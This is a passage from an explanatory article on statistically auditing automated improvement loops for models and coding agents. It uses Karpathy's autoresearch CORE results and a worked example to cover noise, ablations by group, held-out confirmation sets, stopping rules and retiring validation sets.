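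The project's measurements of noise make this result fairly convincing. The project judges performance by CORE, a combined score on 22 tests, with a target of 0.2565. Seven identical runs of the previous recipe scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677, averaging 0.2571. Five runs with the new changes averaged 0.2690, despite training on less data relative to the model's size. If both recipes are equally noisy, the difference of 0.012 is nearly four standard errors. The agent had chosen the changes by validation loss, so CORE was also a partly independent test.

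This shows that the 20 changes together improved one larger model of the same design. It does not show which of them carried over, because there are no published results for the individual changes at 24 layers. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post relaying Karpathy's account, describes the improvements as additive, but nobody can check that at the larger size without those results. A few strong changes could have produced the whole gain, with the rest useless or slightly harmful.

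Removing the changes one at a time and comparing CORE scores would settle little. The average change would account for about 0.0006 of the 0.012 gain, while the difference between the means of two sets of five runs has a standard error of about 0.0033. Validation loss is less noisy, and removing changes in groups of five or ten would produce larger effects.

Some settings do depend on model size. Earlier in the same project, Karpathy found that a batch size tuned on the 12-layer model was too small for one with 26 layers. He later reported on Hacker News that a second round of *autoresearch* cut the time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. That round was not a repeat of the first experiment, because he had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project.

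### A worked example

Suppose a loop tested 200 changes to a coding agent, one per round, and accepted 24. The agent's score on 500 validation items rose by 6 points. The developer has 1,600 unused items and, before looking at any results, reserves half of them for a final check.

On the first 800 items, the final version scores 2 points higher than the original. The two versions differ on 18% of the items in both sets:

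| Measurement | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Validation gain | 6.0 points | 2.3 to 9.7, ignoring selection |
| Audit gain | 2.0 points | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| Validation gain minus audit gain | 4.0 points | −0.7 to 8.7 |

The validation interval is too optimistic because the loop used that score to select versions. The audit doesn't show whether the final version is better at all, and even the 4-point gap only suggests overfitting. It would be premature to install the final version because its estimate is positive, or to discard all 24 changes.

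The developer next removes the changes from the final version in four groups and tests each removal on the same 800 items. Each removal alters the result on about 8% of the items, so the standard error of the measured change in score is 1 point.

| Group removed | Number of changes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for running tests | 3 | −3.0 points |
| Wording of instructions | 12 | +0.6 points |
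| Memory | 5 | +0.4 points |
| Reading of error messages | 4 | −0.4 points |

Only the test-running changes have a clear effect, and it holds up after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons. A version with just those three changes scores 2.9 points above the original on these items. That figure is probably too high, because the same items were used to choose which changes to keep.

The developer therefore decides to install this version only if the whole 95% interval is above zero, then freezes it and compares it with the original on the 800 reserved items. It wins 50 items and loses 30, a gain of 2.5 points with an interval of 0.3 to 4.7. The developer keeps the three changes, rolls back the other 21 and reports this gain. The test is more precise than the first audit because the pruned version differs from the original on only 10% of the items.

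If the interval had included zero, the developer would have returned to the original version or collected more items. Trying another combination of changes on the reserved items would have made them a selection set. These intervals also assume that chance variation is independent between items. If a change involves retraining a model, the training seed affects the results on every item, so the developer must also repeat the training with different seeds.

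### Set the stopping rule in advance

Without a stopping rule, a loop can keep accepting changes long after real progress has ended. Nakajima's loop, for example, stopped only when there were no types of failure left to target.

Before the run, the developer should fix the maximum number of rounds, the schedule of confirmation tests, the smallest gain worth having and how many failed tests end the search. For example, a loop could run for at most 200 rounds, test the current version every 25 rounds and stop after two failures in a row. The audit set must not influence when the loop stops, because stopping when the audit score peaks would favor a score that is high partly by chance.

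The rule must also allow for real improvements that fail the test. In the earlier schedule with 600 confirmation items, the exact test required a gain of 3.3 points and the standard error was 1.8. A system that really gains 4 points between tests fails two in a row about 12% of the time. One that gains 2 points fails both 58% of the time. If the search continues from the unconfirmed version after one failure, the next test covers 50 rounds of progress. This lowers the chance of two failures in the 2-point case to about 27% if the errors in the two tests are independent.

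Stopping after a short lull could mean missing large gains. In *Rehearse* (2026), the plain version of *autoresearch* had improved its validation measure by an average of 3.3% after 30 experiments and 7.1% after 100, so more than half of the measured gain came after experiment 30.

### When to retire the validation set

A validation set stops being useful once its accumulated inflation exceeds the improvements the loop is meant to find, and how soon this happens depends largely on the set's size. After 11 to 20 rounds of Hu and Tang's greedy loops, the inflation relative to the starting version was 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. By then, a 64-item set was a poor guide to gains of a few points, but a 256-item set was still large enough to detect moderately large gains.

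Waiting for clear proof that scores are inflated is risky, because even the 4-point gap in the worked example was inconclusive. It is safer to schedule a new test set in advance, for instance after a fixed number of rounds, and to replace the current one earlier if its items leak to a proposer that should not see them.

The incumbent will often score lower on the new items, which corrects its recorded score and does not mean that the agent has become worse. Harmful changes that the loop has already accepted remain after the items are replaced, so this is also a good time to run the removal tests.
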